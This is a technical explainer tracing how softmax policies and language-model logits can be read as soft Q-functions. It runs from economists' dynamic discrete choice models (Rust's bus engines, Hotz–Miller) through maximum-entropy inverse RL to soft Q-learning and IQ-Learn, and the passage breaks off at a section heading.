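# Reading softmax policies and language models as soft Q-functions

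## Policies, values and language models as choosers of tokens

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents can act to collect reward, a softmax policy picks actions at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each action's score. Every such policy is optimal for some agent that maximizes reward and randomness together. The scores then serve as that agent's soft Q-function, which gives the reward and randomness it can expect from each action onward. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose each piece of text by a softmax over scores, so the description fits them too. Researchers have used this description to build methods for training models and generating text, and some have used it to argue that an ordinary pretrained model already contains a measure of good text.

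### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the current room temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of a 70° target, and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Lambert's sample policy turns the heater on below 70° and leaves it off otherwise. The *transition* is how the next state depends on the current state and action, which is determined here by the physics of the room. Together, these make up a Markov decision process.

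The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, often with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Three steps inside the comfortable band give a return of 3 when γ = 1, but 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 when γ = 0.9. If the process never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

The value V(s) is the expected return from following a policy starting in state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. An action's Q can differ greatly from its immediate reward. At 65°, for example, neither action gives an immediate reward, but turning the heater on has the higher Q because it brings the room into the band sooner.

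### Softmax, entropy and divergence

Lambert's sample policy leaves nothing to chance, whereas a softmax policy always does. It starts from one real number per action, the action's *logit*, and sets

π(a|s) = exp(logit(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(logit(s,a′)/α),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and α is the *temperature*. Suppose the logits are 2 for "on" and 0 for "off". At α = 1 the heater comes on with probability 0.88. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.98, and doubling it lowers it to 0.73. No finite logit produces a probability of exactly zero, so the policy has *full support*. Adding 5 to both logits changes nothing, since the common factor cancels. Such a per-state shift is harmless to the policy, but it does alter any Q-value or reward that someone reads off the logits.

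*Entropy* measures how random a choice is: H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms. A fair coin has entropy 0.69, the thermostat's 0.88/0.12 policy has 0.37, and a choice that is certain has 0. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution R: KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R). It is 0.33 when P is the thermostat's policy and R is a fair coin, and 0.43 when the two are swapped. Lambert points out that the common phrase "KL distance" is only colloquial because of properties like this asymmetry.

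### Soft-optimal behavior

An agent that maximizes return alone never needs to randomize, at least when it can observe the full state. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, worked with an objective that makes randomness worth having. In its discounted form, the agent maximizes

E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

so that α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. A policy that achieves the maximum is *soft-optimal*. For a finite set of actions, three equations describe it; *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) gives them in this notation:

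Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The soft Bellman equation sets Q equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state s′, which includes entropy bonuses. Q leaves out the entropy of the current choice because the agent has already made that choice. The value V is a log-sum-exp of the Q-values, a smoothed version of their maximum over actions. The policy is a softmax over Q-values at temperature α, and V is the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that structural econometricians had reached the same equations from a different starting point.

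Suppose the thermostat's two logits are Q-values, 2 and 0, with α = 1. Then V = log(e² + 1) = 2.13, and exp(2 − 2.13) gives back the probability 0.88. Adding the entropy to the average Q-value gives the same V: 0.88 × 2 + 0.37 = 2.13. V is slightly higher than 2, the Q-value of the best action, because the agent is also rewarded for randomness. As α approaches zero, this bonus vanishes and V approaches the ordinary maximum, but the policy stays random for any α above zero, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes.

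A soft-optimal agent randomizes its current action and, as Haarnoja and colleagues stress, also steers toward states where it will have high entropy later. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single exit and another to a room with ten, with no reward anywhere. An ordinary agent with noise added at the end, such as a softmax over ordinary values, would pick each door half the time. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the soft-optimal agent picks the ten-exit room with probability 10/11, because its score for a door includes the entropy of the choice behind it. All eleven complete routes are then equally likely.

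Notation varies across the literature. Kang writes β for the discount and λ for the entropy weight, while other authors use β for the weights on both entropy and KL divergence. From here on, α is the entropy weight, β the KL weight and γ the discount.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, its last layer produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The model is therefore a policy once we define the states and actions.

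*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a *token-level decision process*. The state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. From the state "The capital of France is", the action "Paris" leads with certainty to "The capital of France is Paris". An end-of-sequence token stops the process. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), this token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves.

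This process is simpler than a heated room in two ways that affect the equations. Transitions are certain, so the expectation drops out of the soft Bellman equation. Texts also end, so the return stays finite without discounting, and γ is usually 1. What remains is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s followed by a).

Each state also contains its own history, so generation can reach a given prefix by only one route, and the states form a tree.

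In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), as is common, the reward is zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which receives a score for the whole response. *CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level process with a coarser, response-level one, where the entire response counts as one action and the episode ends after a single step. Lambert's textbook mostly describes training in the response-level form, and explains γ = 1 as a way to help algorithms treat all the tokens as parts of one action.

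Reading logits as Q-values depends on whether an action is a complete response or a single token. If it is a complete response, Q is the reward for that response and is not defined for individual tokens. If it is a single token, Q also includes expected later reward, so a token's logit could in principle reflect the text still to come. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard practice mixes the two, because developers learn a reward for whole responses and then optimize token by token.

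### Next-token training as imitation

Most of a language model's training involves no reward at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the objective as a search for the model that maximizes

Σ log π(next token | text before it),

summed over every position in every training text. If a model gives the first token of a two-token text probability 0.5 and the second 0.25, the text contributes log 0.5 + log 0.25 = −2.08. That is the logarithm of 0.125, the probability of the whole text, so the procedure amounts to making the training data as probable as possible.

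Next-token training is a form of *behavioral cloning*, the simplest method of imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines imitation learning as the problem of emulating an expert from demonstrations without observing any reward. Behavioral cloning trains a predictor with the states the expert met as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. In next-token training, the expert is the writer, the state is the preceding text, and the action is the next token.

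With the logarithmic loss, cloning the expert's actions selects exactly the same policy as maximizing the probability of the recorded episodes. Foster and colleagues show that the log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of the expert's actions and terms for the environment, which don't depend on the policy. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same equivalence and uses it to argue for other kinds of imitation.

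The expert does not have to be good. Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy and do not assume that it is optimal for anything. In pretraining, the "expert" is the combined habits of everyone who wrote the training text.

Cloning also has the well-known weakness that small errors can compound. A cloned driver who drifts slightly toward the edge of the road meets situations that the recordings never covered, and drifts further. Language models face a similar problem because they generate from their own earlier output. In older analyses, the bound on the shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the episode's length when every step carries reward. Foster and colleagues prove a much better bound for the logarithmic loss when the set of candidate models includes the expert. If the total reward is bounded, for example at 1 for a correct answer, their bound depends on length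 only through the error in fitting the expert's distribution.

Rohatgi and colleagues study the case in which no candidate model matches the expert, which seems more likely when a model of limited size is trained on all the text on the internet. In this case, the error of next-token training, relative to the best candidate, can grow in proportion to sequence length. They prove that no objective that adds up per-token losses can avoid growth of this order. Anyone who infers values from a pretrained model's logits will therefore pick up these errors along with whatever the writers' behavior reveals.

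### Rewards from behavior and from preferences

Cloning copies an expert's actions without estimating the reward the expert was optimizing. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover that reward. In one of Kang's examples, a labor economist watches workers choose between job offers to recover their utility function. In another, an engineer records expert helicopter pilots to extract a reward that a learning algorithm can maximize. In both cases the data contain states and actions but no rewards.

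A *reward model* usually comes from a different kind of evidence. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, scores of 3 and 1 give the first response a 0.88 chance of winning. The thermostat example gave the same figure because the rule is a softmax over two items. Scores of 103 and 101 would fit the comparisons equally well, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert considers learning a reward from preferences closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, though in practice the two differ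 enough that people often treat them as separate fields.

In the token-level process, Rafailov and colleagues define a response's score as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Comparisons of complete responses therefore provide information about these sums but don't determine how much each token contributes.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* uses such a model to train the language model toward high-scoring responses. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing it too hard does damage. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that is easy to follow and badly wrong. As of 2026 most implementations restrain the process with a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a prompt x and response y, the objective is to maximize

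E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Lambert derives the solution, a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better response gets a probability of 0.52 with β = 10, 0.73 with β = 1, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log π_ref, so subtracting β times that average is the same as adding β times the policy's entropy and β times the average of log π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat KL-penalized training as a soft-optimal problem with α = β, in which the reward for each token includes an extra β log π_ref. If the training succeeds, the model is close to soft-optimal for a reward that its developers can write down.

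A model trained only to predict the next token has a softmax but was not trained on any such reward. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the logits of any language model are an optimal soft Q-function for some reward in the token-level process. So even a language model that was never trained on a reward has the same mathematical form as a soft-optimal agent.

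## Recovering preferences from softmax choices, 1987 to 2010

Economists used the equations of soft-optimal behavior decades before anyone applied them to language models. They wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices, and they had to explain why someone facing the same situation twice may choose differently.

### Bus engines and hidden shocks

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine, at an operating cost that rose with mileage, or pay for a rebuilt one and reset the mileage to zero. Rust had about ten years of monthly records and wanted to recover the costs Zurcher was weighing.

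If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same threshold mileage. In the records, replacements happened anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust attributed the unexplained variation to information that Zurcher had and the statistician lacked. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or every service bay might have been full. Zurcher's choice then follows from what he knows, but looks random to someone who sees only the mileage. Rust rejected the easier approach of computing the optimal rule and adding random errors afterwards. He considered it inconsistent because it assumes that Zurcher optimizes and then randomly departs from the optimum.

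In this model, each action a receives a shock ε(a) every month. The agent sees the shocks and picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Rust assumed the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. Independence over time is a strong assumption, since an engine with a hidden defect would have one bad month after another.

The softmax follows in two steps. With a scale of 1 and a mean of zero, the Gumbel distribution is

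P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x−c)),

where c = 0.577 is Euler's constant. The best total, max Q(s,a) + ε(a), lies below x only if every action's total does. Multiplying the probabilities gives

P(best total ≤ x) = exp(−e^(V(s)−x−c)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

The best total is therefore another Gumbel variable. Its mean, V(s), is the expected value of being in state s before the shocks arrive, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], which is the soft Bellman equation.

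The second step gives the choice probabilities. For action a to win with a total of x, its own total must equal x and all the others must lie below it. The density of that event is

e^(Q(s,a)−x−c) · exp(−e^(V(s)−x−c)).

The density of the highest total across all actions is the same expression with V(s) in place of Q(s,a). Dividing the earlier expression by this one gives exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) at every x, so this is the probability that a has the highest total. If the shocks have scale α, the same result holds with Q and V divided by α.

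### An entropy bonus in place of shocks

Machine-learning researchers reached the same rule through work on imitation learning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues sought a reward whose near-optimal behavior closely mimics demonstrations. Many distributions over behavior can match a set of demonstrations, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them. When transitions are deterministic, each path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

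When transitions are random, weighting whole paths by exponentiated reward overvalues risky actions. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10, its average value is 0, but this weighting scores it at log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 9.3, as if the agent could choose the outcome. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) and *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) developed a version for information that arrives over time. In this version, each choice depends only on what the agent has seen so far, and the soft Bellman equation averages over next states. The two versions agree for text, because appending a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state.

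To derive the softmax this way, let the agent choose probabilities p(a) in state s that maximize

Σ p(a) Q(s,a) + α H(p).

The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier η enforces this. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives Q(s,a) − α log p(a) − α − η = 0. So log p(a) is Q(s,a)/α plus a term common to all actions, which makes p a softmax. To check that this is the maximum, call the softmax π and substitute Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) into the objective. It becomes

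V(s) − α KL(p‖π).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = π. The softmax is therefore the unique best choice, and it achieves exactly V(s).

### One model, two explanations

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem about two agents with the same transitions, rewards and discount factor γ. One agent receives independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale 1, and the other receives an entropy bonus with weight 1. Both agents then have the same Q-function, policy and distribution over sequences of states and actions. If the shocks instead had mean m, every Q-value would rise by γm/(1−γ) without changing the policy.

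The entropy bonus matches the shocks because an agent that sees them can pick favorable ones. It takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is large. Kang shows that the average shock of a chosen action is −log π(a|s). For the thermostat with Q-values 2 and 0, the average shock would be 0.13 when it chose "on" and 2.13 when it chose "off". Weighted by the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, these average 0.37, which is the policy's entropy.

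Therefore, no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish an agent that randomizes on purpose from one that never randomizes but knows more than the observer. An agent that values randomness is only one interpretation of the softmax equations.

### What choices reveal about values

Taking logarithms of the softmax gives the identity behind most of the methods in this field:

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

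An action's log-probability, times α, is its Q-value measured from the soft value of the state. For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that choice probabilities determine these differences for a wide class of known shock distributions. With Gumbel shocks, each difference is the log-ratio of two choice probabilities. Rust's method solved the whole decision problem again for every trial setting of the costs, which took about a minute each time on an IBM PC. Hotz and Miller avoided this by estimating choice frequencies from data and converting them into values. They used their method to study married couples' contraceptive choices, a problem with too many states for Rust's approach.

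The probabilities do not determine the level of Q in any state. A state with K actions has K unknown Q-values, but its K probabilities sum to one, so they give only K − 1 independent numbers.

Choices do not determine the reward's overall scale either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that the scale of the reward and the temperature cannot be separated, because doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. Rust had company records that helped set the scale. In one version of his model, replacing an engine cost 9.76 in units set by the shocks, and the records put the average cost at $8,062, so one unit was worth about $826.

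### Shaping the reward without changing the policy

The unknown levels matter because calculating a reward requires values from more than one state. The soft Bellman equation gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], which subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state from a Q-value in the current state.

Take any function of the state, Φ(s), and subtract it from all the Q-values in s. The common amount passes straight through the log-sum-exp, so V(s) also falls by Φ(s). The differences Q − V stay the same, and so does the policy. The reward that goes with the new Q-values is

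[Q(s,a) − Φ(s)] − γ E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

A per-state shift of the logits is equivalent to a potential-based shaping term in the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of shaping in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Conversely, if two rewards produce the same policy at the same α, then Q − V is the same for both. Their Q-values therefore differ only by an amount that depends on the state, and the calculation above shows that the rewards differ by shaping. Behavior in a single environment thus determines the reward up to exactly one free number per state.

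Shaping cannot change what an agent should do, because the shaping terms cancel along any path. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later, on leaving it. In a discounted process with bounded Φ, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that all rewards compatible with a policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transitions and discount stay the same. Choosing Φ = V gives one such reward, α log π(a|s), and makes the soft value zero everywhere.

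### Fixing the levels with an anchor action

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed what an economist must assume, beyond the data, to recover the rewards. They proved for two periods that if the economist fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the present utility and later value of one reference action, only one set of utilities for the other actions fits the observed choices.

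Kang gives the version for endless processes. Suppose that in every state s the reward g(s) of one *anchor action* is known. The identity above says that the anchor's Q-value is V(s) + α log π(anchor|s). The soft Bellman equation says that it is g(s) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows the anchor. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = g(s) − α log π(anchor|s) + γ E[V(s′)].

V is the only unknown, and when γ is below 1 there is exactly one bounded solution. The identity then gives every Q-value, and the soft Bellman equation gives every reward.

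A two-state version of the bus problem illustrates the procedure. An engine is either fresh or worn. If it is not replaced, a fresh engine becomes worn after a month and a worn one stays worn. Replacing either gives a fresh engine next month. Suppose α = 1, γ = 0.5, and the manager replaces fresh engines with probability 0.1 and worn ones with probability 0.5. Replacement is the anchor, with a known reward of −2.

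V(fresh) = −2 + 2.30 + 0.5 × V(fresh), so V(fresh) = 0.61. V(worn) = −2 + 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.61 = −1.00. The Q-value of keeping a fresh engine is 0.61 + log 0.9 = 0.50. The engine is worn in the next period, so subtracting the discounted V(worn) gives a reward of 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. The same steps give a reward of −1.20 for keeping a worn engine. On this reading, a fresh engine earns money, a worn one loses money, and replacing an engine costs more than running a worn one for a month.

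Choosing a different anchor gives a different reward for the same behavior. The table compares three rewards that all reproduce the manager's choices exactly. Its last row gives the predicted behavior for a new kind of engine that stays fresh when kept.

| | Replacing costs 2 | Keeping earns 0 | Reward is log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fresh engine | 1.00 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Replace a fresh engine | −2.00 | −1.90 | −2.30 |
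| Keep a worn engine | −1.20 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Replace a worn engine | −2.00 | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| Chance of replacing a worn engine if fresh ones last | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The original chance of replacing a worn engine was 0.50. The first reward predicts a higher chance in the new environment, the second a lower chance, and the third the same chance. The original data don't favor any of these predictions, but observing the same manager in both environments could help distinguish them.

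Even teaching materials on the bus problem differ in which action they use as the anchor. Kang uses replacement, while the lecture note *Hotz-Miller approach* sets the reward of not replacing to zero. Kang also treats the replacement cost as part of the specification, but Rust estimated it. He could do so because he assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine has zero operating costs. These assumptions fix the reward levels and are easier to defend than assuming that a worn engine costs nothing to run.

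Identifying the discount factor requires a similar assumption. Rust fitted his model once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with 0, which describes a manager who ignores the future. In the second fit, operating costs had to rise about 27 times as steeply with mileage to account for the same replacements. The forward-looking version fitted better, but that comparison assumed that costs rise linearly with mileage. Magnac and Thesmar show that if rewards can take any form, choices alone do not determine the discount factor, and a model with a discount factor of 0 can fit just as well.

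### Why text has no obvious anchor

Text meets most of these requirements. The transitions are known exactly, and the usual discount is 1. However, text lacks an action whose reward is known in every state. Economists can often use an outside option, such as buying nothing, and reasonably give it a reward of zero, but text has no token that means "do nothing".

The end-of-sequence token comes closest to a usable anchor. Since no reward follows it, setting its own reward to zero would give V(s) = −α log π(end|s), which is easy to compute. But this would give stopping in mid-sentence the same reward as stopping after a complete answer. Suppose α = 1 and a model ends its text with probability 0.000001 in mid-sentence and 0.5 after a full stop. The soft value is then 13.8 in mid-sentence and 0.69 after the full stop. The reward for the full stop would be about 13 above its log-probability, and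 the reward for the first word of the next sentence would be about 13 below its log-probability. These large differences come from the choice of anchor. Moreover, in most uses the reward for ending a response is the score of the whole response, which is what researchers want to find.

An ordinary word is no better as the anchor. If the anchor were "the", the recursion for V would follow the text through "the the the the", where a model's probabilities are based on little training data. Knowing the value of finished text does not solve the problem either. Magnac and Thesmar found that even with terminal dates or absorbing states, an assumption about the reference action is still needed in every period, which for text means at every prefix.

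Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state, under any chosen reference policy, works as well as fixing a single action's reward. One could therefore assume that token rewards average zero over the vocabulary at every step. This would give a unique reward function, but nothing about language makes the assumption true.

Shaping does not affect comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt. If finished text has a value of zero and γ = 1, the shaping terms along any response add up to −Φ(prompt). Every compatible reward therefore gives response y to prompt x a total of α log π(y|x) plus a constant that depends only on x, so it ranks the responses by their log-probabilities.

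## From soft Q-learning to inverse soft Q-learning, 2017 to 2023

The bus problem has few enough states to list in a table. Around 2017, machine-learning researchers began to estimate soft Q-functions with neural networks, which can handle inputs such as camera images and robot joint angles. They started with the forward problem, in which the agent receives rewards and must find a soft-optimal policy. Later work addressed the inverse problem of inferring a Q-function and a reward from an expert's behavior.

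### Learning soft Q-values from rewards

*Soft Q-learning*, the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, solves the soft Bellman equation by starting with any Q-values, computing V from them, replacing each Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], and repeating until the values settle. When a neural network represents Q, each update reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on stored experience. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, the sum inside V becomes an integral, and a second network learns to draw approximate samples from the policy. In one test, a simulated swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft Q-learning run swam forward, while 20% of runs with DDPG, a standard method that learns a deterministic policy, settled on swimming backward. In a maze with one blocked passage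 and one open one, all the soft Q-learning runs found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the soft Bellman equation from single steps to whole paths. When transitions are deterministic, a soft-optimal policy satisfies V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) at every step. Adding up n steps cancels the values in between:

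V(s₁) − γⁿ V(sₙ₊₁) = Σ γ^(i−1) [ r(sᵢ,aᵢ) − α log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) ].

This holds along every path, including paths the agent would rarely take. Ordinary optimal values lack this property, because the rewards that follow a bad action fall short of them. Conversely, the paper proves that a policy and a value function are both optimal if they satisfy the one-step equation everywhere. Its algorithm, *path consistency learning*, reduces the squared gap between the two sides on paths from any source. In one version, a single network's Q-values determine both the policy and V, whereas actor-critic methods train separate policy and value networks. The algorithm outperformed strong Q-learning and actor-critic methods on several benchmarks.

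The two main families of reinforcement learning algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well, and Q-learning methods, which fit predictions of return. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that the two coincide in the soft setting. They wrote Q as V + α log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy, and substituted this into the squared-error loss of Q-learning. If the actions come from the current policy, the gradient splits into a policy gradient and a term that fits V. On Atari video games, the soft versions of both methods did as well as the standard ones or slightly better. They offered the equivalence as a partial explanation of why Q-learning can choose good actions even though its Q-values are often very inaccurate estimates of future reward.

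### Imitation as a contest

Inverse reinforcement learning is often adversarial. One step searches for a reward that is high for the expert and low for the learner, and another trains the learner on that reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, alternates between the two steps.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from the same contest. With α = 1, they maximize over rewards r, and minimize over policies π, the quantity

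E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The averages are over the states and actions that the expert and the learner visit, with a visit at time t weighted by (1−γ)γ^t. H(π) is the learner's entropy with the same weights, and ψ is a penalty on the reward. For a fixed reward, the minimization over π is a complete soft-optimal control problem. The program has to solve this problem again, at least approximately, whenever the reward changes, and alternating between reward and policy updates often makes training unstable.

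### From two searches to one

Garg and colleagues removed the contest by searching for a Q-function in place of a reward. For any policy π, let

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

The *inverse soft Bellman operator* turns Q into a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)].

For a fixed policy and γ below 1, this is a linear system with exactly one Q for each r, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards.

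Substituting this reward simplifies the learner's part of the objective. In each state the learner visits, its average reward plus entropy equals V^π(s) − γ E[V^π(s′)]. Along a path, each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state remains. The objective becomes

E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′)] − (1−γ) E[V^π(s₀)] − ψ(r).

The policy now enters only through V^π, and a larger V^π lowers the objective. By the derivation of the softmax, V^π(s) equals the log-sum-exp V(s) minus the KL divergence from π to the softmax of Q. The softmax policy therefore maximizes V^π in every state at once, so the inner problem has a closed-form solution.

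If ψ depends only on rewards along the expert's path, it combines with the first term into a concave function φ. What remains is a single maximization over Q:

E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

V is a convex function of the Q-values, so this objective is concave wherever φ is also increasing. A concave objective has no local maximum worse than the global one, so a search can't get stuck at one. This guarantee holds when the Q-values are optimized directly, as in a table, but it does not carry over to optimizing the weights of a neural network.

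### When Q and reward determine each other

The map between Q and r stays one-to-one when V is the log-sum-exp, again for γ below 1. Kang proves that if two Q-functions differ by at most d, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most d, so applying the soft Bellman equation once shrinks the difference to at most γd. Applying it to two solutions for the same reward changes neither, so the difference between them must be zero.

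With γ = 1 in a process that never ends, the map is no longer one-to-one, because adding 5 to every Q-value adds 5 to every V and leaves the reward unchanged. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the final value is known, as with length-limited text, working backward from the end gives a unique Q-function again.

Demonstrations cannot distinguish between Q-functions that differ only by a per-state shift. A one-to-one map does not remove this ambiguity, so choosing among them requires some other criterion.

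### What the reward penalty does

In IQ-Learn, the choice comes from ψ. The cancellation along paths also works on the expert's data, and with a squared penalty on the reward the method then minimizes

−E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4c) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²],

where c sets how weak the penalty is. Since Q − V is log π, the first term is the loss of behavioral cloning, and without the penalty nothing else would remain, a special case that later work applied to next-token training. The second term is the squared reward. A per-state shift leaves the first term unchanged but alters the second, so the penalty selects levels that keep rewards small along the expert's path. It does the job of the economist's anchor action, but it expresses a preference for small rewards and no knowledge of what the expert valued. It also pulls the policy slightly away from the expert's.

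Other penalties correspond to other ways of measuring the distance between the learner's behavior and the expert's. A limit on the size of rewards gives total variation distance, and a limit on how steeply they change gives Wasserstein distance. The squared penalty gives the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ (ρ − ρ_E)² / ρ_E,

where ρ(s,a) and ρ_E(s,a) are the learner's and the expert's weighted frequencies of taking action a in state s. For a given learner, the best reward under this penalty is

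r(s,a) = 2c (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)).

With c = 1, the reward is 1 for an action that the learner takes half as often as the expert, 0 for one it takes equally often, and −4 for one it takes three times as often. The reward measures how far the learner falls short of the expert's frequencies. A perfect match would make it zero everywhere, but a soft-optimal agent with zero reward only maximizes entropy. Some mismatch therefore remains at the solution unless the expert also only maximizes entropy.

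In one test on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, χ² divergence performed about as well as the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences, while KL divergence did worse. The test used a single demonstration and ten random seeds.

### Results with few demonstrations

Garg and colleagues first tested the method offline, with no access to the environment during training. On three small control tasks, they gave it 1 to 15 demonstrations by a trained Q-learning agent and kept only every 5th or 20th step. One demonstration was enough to match that agent at Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed arm, and nearly enough at CartPole, which involves balancing a pole.

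They then let the learner interact with simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Cloning, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 10 | IQ-Learn, 10 | IQ-Learn, 1 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,322 | 3,529 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,701 | 4,280 | 5,154 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,730 | 4,417 | 5,212 | 5,134 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,272 | 3,997 | 4,683 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
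| Humanoid | 2,057 | 372 | 5,288 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn with one demonstration scored higher on all five tasks than behavioral cloning and GAIL did with ten. Its smallest lead was 224 points, over GAIL on Hopper.

The experts in these tests were trained with soft actor-critic, which maximizes reward plus entropy. They therefore came close to meeting the method's assumption about experts, which human demonstrators may not.

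For Atari games, the learner received 20 demonstrations per game from ordinary Q-learning agents. IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders against the expert's 823, 320 on Breakout against 376, and 3,025 on BeamRider against 4,295. On Qbert it beat the expert, with 12,940 against 11,496. GAIL stayed close to random play even after a million steps.

Garg and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 on Hopper. The Hopper comparison used totals for whole episodes, which is a lenient test because shaping terms can distort the rewards at individual steps but largely cancel over an episode. CartPole is an even more lenient test. Its true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so any learned reward with a steady positive average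 would track it through episode length alone. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and do not transfer easily to a new one.

### Which states follow which

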